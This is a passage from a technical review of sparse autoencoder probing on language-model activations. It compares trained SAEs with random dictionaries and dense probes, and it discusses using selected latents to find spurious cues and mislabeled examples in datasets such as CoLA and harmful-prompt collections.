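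$$\text{separation} \approx 4.5\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt V}, \qquad \text{AUC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{separation}}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

What matters, then, is how much of the variance comes from the difference between the classes. If the classes are equally common and this share is $s$, then $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sqrt V = 2\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$, which gives:

| Share of variance between the classes | Typical random direction | Best of 131,072 |
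|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.93 |

These are rough figures. They leave out the ReLU and assume normally distributed scores, enough labels to identify the best direction, and within-class variation spread over many directions.

Concentrated variance helps random directions only if the class difference accounts for much of that variance. The largest component of variance often has little to do with the task. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance of activations in the middle layers of ten language models. On four text classification tasks, probes on that component alone had an average accuracy of only 38% to 40%, and removing it changed the dense probe's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. A component like this adds only noise along most random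 directions.

A random direction that happens to overlap with the target does separate the classes, so it still scores well on new texts, unlike a latent selected by chance when labels are scarce. Nested cross-validation and shuffled labels therefore can't rule it out. Only a comparison with a random dictionary can show that the SAE's training wasn't needed.

### Random dictionaries on real models

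Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made this comparison with SAEs in which some parts stayed random. They trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, among others, on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. For each, they also trained three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions keep their random starting values.
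- In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They then ran the sparse-probing test from SAEBench, which selects latents by mean difference and covers five kinds of task, such as identifying a person's profession or the topic of a news story. The table averages the task accuracies over both SAE designs and all three layers, at an L0 of 160. The starting directions were uniformly random.

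| SAE | $k=1$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.768 | 0.875 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.724 | 0.805 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.700 | 0.790 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.682 | 0.775 |

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones is too strong for their results as a whole. The probing scores they cite, 0.69 for the best restricted version and 0.72 for the fully trained one, come from one SAE design on one layer of Gemma, with $k = 1$. With three runs of each SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons at $k = 1$. The average gaps are larger at $k = 5$, where they report no significance tests.

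The restricted versions also differ in how random a probe's inputs are. A probe reads only the encoder's output, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. The soft-frozen decoder can also change considerably. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a target perpendicular to that starting point, far above the best random direction's 0.08.

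The frozen encoder is therefore the best test of whether the learned directions help a probe. Full training raised accuracy over the frozen encoder by 0.086 at $k = 1$ and 0.100 at $k = 5$, which is a substantial dictionary effect. But the frozen encoder still achieved about 70% of the fully trained SAE's margin over guessing, which would score 0.50 on these tasks.

Some of the frozen encoders were initialized with random directions that followed the covariance of real activations, so they favored the directions of greatest variance. These encoders did worse than uniformly random ones in all six comparisons at $k = 5$ and in five of six at $k = 1$, probably because the directions of greatest variance, like the dominant component described above, carry little information about these tasks.

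*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes a stricter control. It takes a public SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and replaces its weights with random ones. A single threshold for all the latents gives the random version an L0 of 124.5, almost the same as the original's 124.7. A second control keeps the trained encoder but shuffles the decoder, so that each latent contributes some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. These are the accuracies at $k = 5$:

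| SAE | Three SAEBench datasets | Probing test based on the 113 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Random, same L0 | 0.744 | 0.745 |

The differences are more trustworthy than the scores, because the same paper elsewhere reports an accuracy of 0.806 for the trained SAE on the 113 datasets at the same $k$. The dictionary effect here is 0.114 on one test and 0.136 on the other. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoders give 0.118 and 0.096 for the same layer, so the effect is roughly 0.1 in two independent studies.

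The shuffled decoder shows that a probing score contains no information about the decoder directions, because the probe never uses them. Any effect of the dictionary on the score comes from the trained encoder. A researcher who wants to change a model's behavior by adding a latent's decoder direction therefore needs a different test. The audit includes one, which measures whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. Shuffling the decoder reduced the score on this test from 0.697 to 0.290.

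Korznikov and colleagues suggest that having many latents can by itself inflate probing scores, since some latents will correlate with almost any concept. The calculation for random directions supports this, but going from 16,384 to 131,072 directions raises the best cosine by only about 11%. In the audit, a public SAE with about 65,000 latents did no better than one with about 16,000 for the same layer. At $k = 1$, the wider SAE had an accuracy of 0.722 on the standard SAEBench tasks, compared with 0.756 for the narrower one, and both scored 0.763 on the 113 datasets. The SAEs may differ in more than width, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of latents, but it makes a large advantage for wider SAEs unlikely.

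The high score of random dictionaries matters less when researchers compare trained SAEs with one another under a single selection rule. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs this way and found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on sparse probing. The random baseline still matters for interpreting each score. An accuracy of 0.75 at $k = 5$ does not show that a dictionary is even weakly meaningful if a random one would score as well. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing as a diagnostic and acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of their benchmark's tasks.

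### Random latents from a trained SAE

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also reports the selection effect for trained SAEs. It tests probes on four datasets: movie reviews, product reviews, news topics and emotions. Every probe uses averages over the first 64 tokens, so the dense probe sees the same text as the SAE probe. The paper selects latents by mutual information, separately inside each cross-validation fold. The table gives average accuracies in percent:

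| Model | 1 selected latent | 20 selected | 100 selected | 20 random | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 80.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 55.6 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 48.0 | 79.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 46.8 | 83.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 59.7 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 45.7 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 45.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 46.7 | 86.2 |
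| Gemma 2 2B | 59.2 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 48.3 | 86.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 47.1 | 86.4 |

The news and emotion tasks have four and six classes, so guessing would average about 35% if the classes were equally common. Twenty random latents do somewhat better than that but worse than one selected latent. With 20 latents, the selection effect averages 31 percentage points.

This figure is large partly because random latents are a weak baseline. The control draws only from latents that are active somewhere in the data, but these SAEs activate at most 64 of their 3,072 to 16,384 latents on any token, so many latents must be silent on most of the test texts. A stricter control would draw random latents that are active about as often as the selected ones. It would show how much of the benefit comes from finding latents relevant to the label, and how much from avoiding ones that are rarely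 active.

The random latents also come from the trained dictionary, so comparing against them doesn't test whether training it helped. A random dictionary with labeled selection might have scored 50% or 70% on these tasks. Even with the large gain from selection, the SAE probe scores below the dense probe in every model, by 5 to 7 points with 20 selected latents and by 1 to 4 points with 100.

The same paper keeps the selection rule but changes the dictionary by training SAEs on activations without the dominant principal component. In the models where that component had caused trouble, the share of the 50 most important latents with a match in a second training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Average probing accuracy with 20 latents changed by less than one point in every model, possibly because the unstable latents made up only about 1% of each dictionary and the selection step could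 avoid them. Probing accuracy can therefore stay nearly the same when the dictionary changes in ways that matter a lot for other purposes.

### Tests with known features

No one knows a language model's true features, so they can't be used as a probe's inputs. The closest substitute is a dictionary built with labels. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built one for GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For each relevant attribute, such as which name the sentence repeats, they took the average activation vector of the examples with a given value and subtracted the overall average. They compared SAEs with this dictionary on reconstructing the model's activations, editing attributes and interpreting latents.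 Some SAEs trained on the task's own sentences could edit attributes about as well as the dictionary could.

This sets a useful standard for editing a model, but it wouldn't work as a perfect dictionary for probing. For a yes-or-no property with balanced classes, the method gives the direction

$$\bar x^{+} - \tfrac12(\bar x^{+} + \bar x^{-}) = \tfrac12(\bar x^{+} - \bar x^{-}),$$

which is just the difference between the class averages. A probe that used it would be a simple dense probe under another name. To compare a trained SAE with a perfect dictionary, researchers need synthetic activations built from features that they chose themselves.

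*SynthSAEBench* provides these controls. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features can be active only when a more general one is, as a feature for a dog breed might require the feature for dogs. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than there are true features.

On this benchmark, the best SAE design has an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression. The SAE latents may score lower partly because their cut-off is not tuned. A latent counts as detecting its feature whenever its value is above zero, whereas each supervised probe has a cut-off tuned with labels. Raising the number of active latents increases recall but lowers precision, which suggests that many of the false positives are weak activations that a higher cut-off could remove.

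Korznikov and colleagues found much worse recovery in a more crowded synthetic setting, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When features varied in frequency, as they do in real text, TopK recovered 43% of them, and the other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of a good dictionary, which is one reason researchers turned to probing as a test.

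*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checks whether probing is any better. It trains 35 SAEs of five designs on the standard version of SynthSAEBench and measures their true quality in two ways. One pairs decoder directions with true features and averages the absolute cosines. The other is the F1 score of each latent as a detector for its matching feature. The paper then ranks the SAEs by probing accuracy and compares that ranking with their true quality. These are the rank correlations with the cosine measure:

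| What the probe detects | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| One rare feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| A combination of rare features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

The common features are the 4,096 most frequent, which the SAE has enough capacity to learn. For these, probing scores track true quality fairly well, and the best $k$ depends on the concept. At $k = 16$, scores for single features are too close to perfect to rank the SAEs well, but combinations of two or three features need more latents, so their scores can still differ between SAEs. This fits Till's point that a composite concept can require several latents even in an ideal SAE.

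The rare features serve as a negative control, since an SAE that hasn't learned a feature shouldn't score well on it. The correlations were low here, but for single rare features they rose to about 0.7 in two other synthetic models, where features were more often active or varied more in strength. A probe can apparently detect a feature that the SAE lacks from latents correlated with it. A good score at $k = 16$ therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary contains the concept, even when the features are this simple.

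Probing agrees less well with the F1 measure. For single common features, the correlation is 0.31 at $k = 1$ and −0.22 at $k = 16$. According to the paper, this is because a probe learns its own cut-off, so it doesn't penalize a latent for being active too often. This may also partly explain why Kantamneni and colleagues got their best probes from SAEs with a high L0. Extra weak activations do little harm to a classifier that can discount them, although they make a latent harder to interpret.

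The audit also includes a perfect dictionary, which has the true directions and returns the exact strength of each of the 4,096 common features. For those features, any shortfall in a probe's score would come from the selection, the classifier or the choice of $k$. The perfect dictionary also tests the benchmarks. One SAEBench metric, based on removing a misleading cue from a classifier, ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, which shows that the metric is unreliable.

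### How small a difference a probe can detect

A control is useful only if the difference it is meant to reveal is larger than the noise. The audit reran each benchmark five times on one SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. From the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the five scores, it estimated how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is significant at the 95% level:

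$$t_{0.025,\,4}\cdot \hat\sigma\sqrt2 \approx 3.93\,\hat\sigma.$$

| Probing test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEBench, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Standard SAEBench, $k=5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 113 datasets, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113 datasets, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The gap of about 0.1 between trained and random encoders is well above all of these thresholds. The gap of 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues highlight is below the threshold for a single run of the standard test at $k = 1$. It is also close to the standard deviation of 0.026 that they report over three runs of the fully trained SAE, so this one comparison provides little evidence either way.

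Training the same SAE design again produces a different SAE, and rerunning the test on one SAE does not capture this variation. To measure it, the audit trained four closely related versions of the Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of the 34 SAEBench scores it examined clearly distinguished the versions from one another. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were the 113-dataset probing test at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ and a test of how cleanly latents separate different attributes. Each of the three training runs gave a different winner on the standard probing test at $k = 1$ and on the 113-dataset test at $k = 16$.

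Probing tests distinguished SAEs better when the SAEs differed more. The audit compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 50 or 100 active latents, and measured the differences in their average scores relative to the fluctuation between checkpoints of one SAE. This ratio was 5.4 to 6.6 for the 113-dataset test, about 2.8 to 4.2 for the standard probing test, and 14.2 for reconstruction error. Scores on the 113-dataset test also rose during training, as they should if the test measures something that training improves. According to the audit, this test is the most reliable of those it examined, apart from the reconstruction measures. It can detect a substantial dictionary effect, but if a new SAE design leads by 0.005 in a single training run, that is not good evidence that its dictionary is better.

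### Comparisons that are still missing

The table shows which parts of the design the studies discussed so far have covered. "Synthetic" means the result comes only from synthetic activations.

| Dictionary | Top $k$ by labels | Random $k$ | By description alone | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channels | Gao and colleagues | none | none | dense probes |
| Principal components | *ICA Lens* | none | none | close to a dense probe |
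| Random dictionary | Korznikov and colleagues; *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | none | none | none |
| Trained SAE | most studies | *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | none | Gallifant and colleagues; Bricken and colleagues |
| Perfect dictionary | *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (synthetic) | none | none | Barin-Pacela and colleagues (synthetic) |

The most important missing control is a random dictionary with randomly selected latents. Without it, no one can calculate the effect of selection on random directions, or how that effect differs between random and trained dictionaries. Existing results can't be combined to supply it, because the studies of random dictionaries and the study of random latents used different tasks, SAEs and selection rules. A single experiment needs to test trained and random dictionaries, each with latents selected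 by activation and at random, alongside a dense probe on the same texts.

Gallifant and colleagues gave their classifier all the latents of a trained SAE. Repeating the experiment with all the latents of a random dictionary would help to explain their results, because thousands of random ReLU units also let a linear classifier learn nonlinear boundaries. If the random units worked as well as the trained latents, this extra flexibility could account for any advantage over a dense probe.

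Choosing latents by description alone is the most direct test of whether people can use a dictionary without labeled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank latents by their descriptions, but only after labels had narrowed the choice to eight. A proper test would search the descriptions of the whole dictionary and use labels only to fit the classifier. This test should include random latents too, because a latent can have a plausible description even if its encoder was never trained. Korznikov and colleagues found that about 30% of the latents from one frozen random encoder had descriptions that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy.

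Researchers could also replace the language model with one whose weights are random. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that SAEs produce features even from such a model. Probing it would show how much of a score reflects the words in the text rather than what the model has learned. Detecting the phrase "living room" might require little more than the words, but judging whether one sentence follows from another should require much more.

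These controls would take little compute. A random dictionary requires no training beyond setting its thresholds, and according to the audit, the 113-dataset test takes 5 to 15 minutes per SAE once the activations are stored. But the controls are missing for the conditions in which SAE probes were supposed to be most useful, because the studies of random dictionaries on real models didn't vary the number of labels or test on a different kind of text. A trained dictionary might have a larger advantage over a random one under these conditions, because its latents are more likely to respond to the concept itself than to something that accompanies it by chance. The advantage might instead be smaller if labeled selection picks the same accidental cues from both dictionaries.

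## Reading the selected latents to find faults in a dataset

A ranked list of latents can be useful even if nobody trains a probe on it. The latents that best separate the two classes may respond to something unrelated to the intended concept, such as the punctuation or length of the texts. If so, the dataset has a fault that would mislead any classifier trained on it. A search for such faults could go as follows:

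1. Score every latent on the labeled texts, for example by mean difference, and take the top 10 or 20.
2. For each one, read the texts in the dataset on which it is most active, and some on which it is inactive.
3. Write down in plain words what the latent responds to, and ask whether that should matter for the label.
4. If it shouldn't, count how often the suspected cue occurs in each class. This no longer requires the SAE.
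5. If the latent does fit the task, read the texts on which it disagrees with the label, because some of those labels may be wrong.
6. Correct the data and rank the latents again, since another cue may now come to the top.

Reading whole texts is important in steps 2 and 5. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) tested a tool that ranks latents by how often a text classifier is right or wrong when they are active. The tool showed only the most active token in each text and a few tokens around it. Five doctoral students who tried it found latents with high error rates, but couldn't tell from the snippets whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Pasting a snippet back into the tool could also give different activations, because a latent's value can depend on tokens the snippet leaves out.

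### Cues that happen to predict the label

In their study of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues first compared harmful prompts from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the prompts and found questions only in Alpaca, since the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe could have done well by treating every question as harmless. The team also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and made the formatting uniform.

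They doubt they would have noticed the missing questions from linear probes alone, without reading through the data. They also point out that the SAE can belong to a different model from the one researchers intend to probe. The fault is in the texts, so an SAE for a small public model can reveal it before anyone trains a probe on a larger one.

Bricken and colleagues had found a similar cue in their synthetic prompts about biology. A latent for instructions on academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, had a large weight toward "harmless". It was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. When they removed the latent and retrained the classifier, its scores fell on several test sets, because those sets contained the same cue. A fall in test score after a latent is removed therefore doesn't prove that the latent is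 relevant to the task.

In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. The probes read only the last token, so they could use this difference directly. A dense probe had an AUC of 0.975 on the same task, so it probably used other information as well.

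Finding a cue is easier than making a probe ignore it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied classifiers trained on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, many of which contained only one class. In such data, anything that identifies a prompt's source also predicts its label. Fomin refitted a classifier on SAE latents with each dataset left out in turn, and measured how much of each latent's weight survived:

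$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$. Fomin counted a latent as a shortcut if leaving out one of the datasets cut its weight by at least half. By this measure, 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts in a Llama model, and 44% were in a Gemma model. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% with other thresholds. The figure may include some legitimate latents, since a latent for a kind of attack that occurs in only one dataset would also lose weight when that dataset is left out.

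Six of the 14 latents were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so comparing the classes would have made them look useful. But removing all 14 changed the AUC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents carried similar information. Correcting the texts, as Smith and colleagues did, removes a cue from every latent and from the raw activations.

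### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

CoLA is a widely used collection of English sentences that linguists have labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in their million-latent SAE that was active on ungrammatical sentences and predicted the CoLA labels with an AUC of 0.76. They then read the sentences labeled acceptable on which the latent was most active. Many of these looked ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco."

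To estimate how many labels were wrong, they had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority vote, which disagreed with 25% of the labels. CoLA's creators had earlier asked five doctoral students in linguistics to judge sentences, and the students' combined judgment disagreed with 13% of the labels.

The 25% figure depends on the prompt given to the language models. Subhash and Josh say in an earlier post on the same experiment that the results were sensitive to it. Their final prompt asked about grammar and punctuation, including a period at the end. This is stricter than asking whether a sentence is acceptable English, so some of the disagreements may not be errors in CoLA.

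The latent is not a reliable test of grammar either. One of the five sentences where it conflicts most strongly with the labels ends "and seduce Ishtar he did", a literary but correct word order. It also failed to flag "The politician perjured his aide", which is wrong because people can perjure only themselves.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested three classifiers against the language models' vote: the single latent, an SAE probe on 128 latents, and a dense probe. All three agreed with the vote about 75% of the time, roughly as often as the original labels did. But on the sentences where the vote differed from the original label, the single latent agreed with the vote most often, and the dense probe agreed much less often than either SAE classifier.

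Part of this result is arithmetic. With only two possible labels, agreeing with the vote on these sentences means disagreeing with the original label. A probe that had learned to reproduce CoLA's labels perfectly would score 0%, and flipping a coin would score 50%. And if two classifiers are equally accurate overall, the one that does better on these sentences must do worse on the rest. Here is an example with invented accuracies:

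| Classifier | Labels the vote confirms (75%) | Labels the vote rejects (25%) | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Single latent | 80% | 60% | 75% |

The latent is therefore no better as a grammar classifier overall, but it makes different mistakes. Subhash and Josh explain that a single latent can't adapt to wrong labels, because what it responds to is already fixed. This makes the latent useful for finding labels worth checking, even though labels were needed to select it.

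### Finding the same faults with a dense probe

At first, Kantamneni and colleagues thought that only SAE probes could find these faults. Neel Nanda then suggested looking for the punctuation cue with an ordinary logistic regression probe. They ran the probe trained to tell AI text from human text on about 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and averaged its scores for each distinct token. The check worked, as most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation, often a period combined with a quotation mark or bracket.

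A dense probe also found the errors in CoLA. The team listed the sentences labeled grammatical that the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical, and most of them were indeed ungrammatical. The sentence about tobacco was among the top five for both the dense probe and the latent. A probe trained on partly wrong labels can still reveal errors if it learns the general pattern without fitting every exception.

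Marks says the check on the Pile is arguably an interpretability technique itself, because it examines what the probe's direction means instead of just using the probe's predictions. If so, the check's success reduces the credit due to SAEs but not to interpretability in general.

The SAE still had two advantages. It was convenient, because Neuronpedia, a public website, already had descriptions and example texts for many latents. An SAE also lists several cues separately, whereas a dense probe combines everything it has learned into one score. Subhash and Josh expect that the check on the Pile could miss the second or third most relevant cue, while a list of latents might still show it.

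But ready-made descriptions can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues give these examples, in which a latent's description doesn't match what it seems to detect:

| Task | What the description mentions | What the latent seems to detect | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is by AI or a person | statistical or numerical data | punctuation | 0.82 |
| Place is in Italy | names of researchers and scientific authors | Italian subjects | 0.99 |
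| Topic of a news article (three tasks) | mathematical or programming notation | length of the text | 0.99 |

Someone who relied on the description in the first row would look for an excess of numbers in one class and miss the periods. The second description could lead a researcher to discard a relevant latent. The latent in the third row ranked first on three news tasks and also on a fourth task, which is suspicious regardless of its description.

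One way to fix poor latent descriptions is to write new ones for the top latents. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* for the 200 latents whose frequencies differ most between two datasets. A language model then summarizes the differences as hypotheses, and a separate step checks every text for each hypothesized property. This check matters more than the descriptions because it can reject a hypothesis based on a bad description.

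### Cleaning the data helps both probes

Cleaning a dataset with an SAE can make the SAE probe look less useful relative to a dense probe. Suppose all the questions in the training data are harmless. A dense probe will probably learn to lower its score for questions, and may then miss a harmful request phrased as a question. If researchers notice this pattern through an SAE latent and add harmful questions to the data, lowering the score for questions no longer helps the dense probe fit the data. The dense probe then performs better on new data, but a table of results won't show that the SAE contributed to the improvement.

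Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this presumably happened in their study, but they report no measurement of the effect. To measure it, researchers would have to train both kinds of probe on the original and the cleaned data, then test all four probes on the same new texts. The improvement would count in favor of SAEs only to the extent that other methods would have missed the cues. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the cues without an SAE, given more time.

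### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Researchers who probe for spam choose the concept before they begin, whereas those who ask what makes people click on a headline are trying to find the concept. "Unknown" here means that researchers can't say in advance which concept will answer their question. Surprise is a familiar idea, for example, but they may not know that it predicts clicks.

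Peng and colleagues place the negative results on the 113 datasets in the first category. They argue that an unreliable latent does less harm in the second, because once researchers have named a concept, they can look for it directly in the texts without the latent. The "living room" latent that failed on French text would still have correctly shown what distinguished the English examples.

Searching for dataset faults fits their definition of discovery, even though the ranking is supervised. The labels determine which latent ranks first, but nobody specified beforehand that it would respond to question marks or periods. The same is true of their main example, a method by Movva and colleagues that generates hypotheses from labeled texts. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selects the latents that predict the label, and has a language model describe them. Selecting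 latents by how well they predict the label is also the selection step of an SAE probe, and the dictionary's contribution is to provide units that people can read.

Whether SAEs do this better than the alternatives depends on the baseline. Peng and colleagues report that Movva's method produced more statistically significant and more helpful hypotheses than selecting single dimensions of the original representations, which is as weak a baseline here as it is in probing. The method also beat topic models, counts of short phrases and prompting a language model, which are fairer baselines. Peng and colleagues don't list a comparison with a dense probe interpreted through its highest-scoring texts.

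The study of 113 datasets did include that baseline, and it matched the SAE on both faults. So the distinction between known and unknown concepts can't explain all the disappointing results, because here SAEs had no unique ability even to discover unknown ones. However, the team already knew about the periods when they examined the dense probe's top tokens. Besides punctuation, the list contained the letter Q and the marker that opens a text, so someone who didn't know about the periods might not have known which entries to pursue.

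Planting faults in a dataset allows a fairer test, because the researchers know what there is to find. Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with an artificial correlation, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. Without using labels, they searched for pairs of latents that were often active on the same texts but had unrelated descriptions. This recovered the planted correlations, whereas a language model asked to find correlations in the same texts sometimes missed them when the order of the texts changed. The SAE method also found larger differences between datasets than language models did, at a half to an eighth of the cost. These results support using SAEs for discovery, but they compare SAEs with language models rather than with dense probes. Testing SAEs against dense probes would require planted faults in labeled data, including some that are only the second or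 third strongest cue, and readers who don't know what the faults are.
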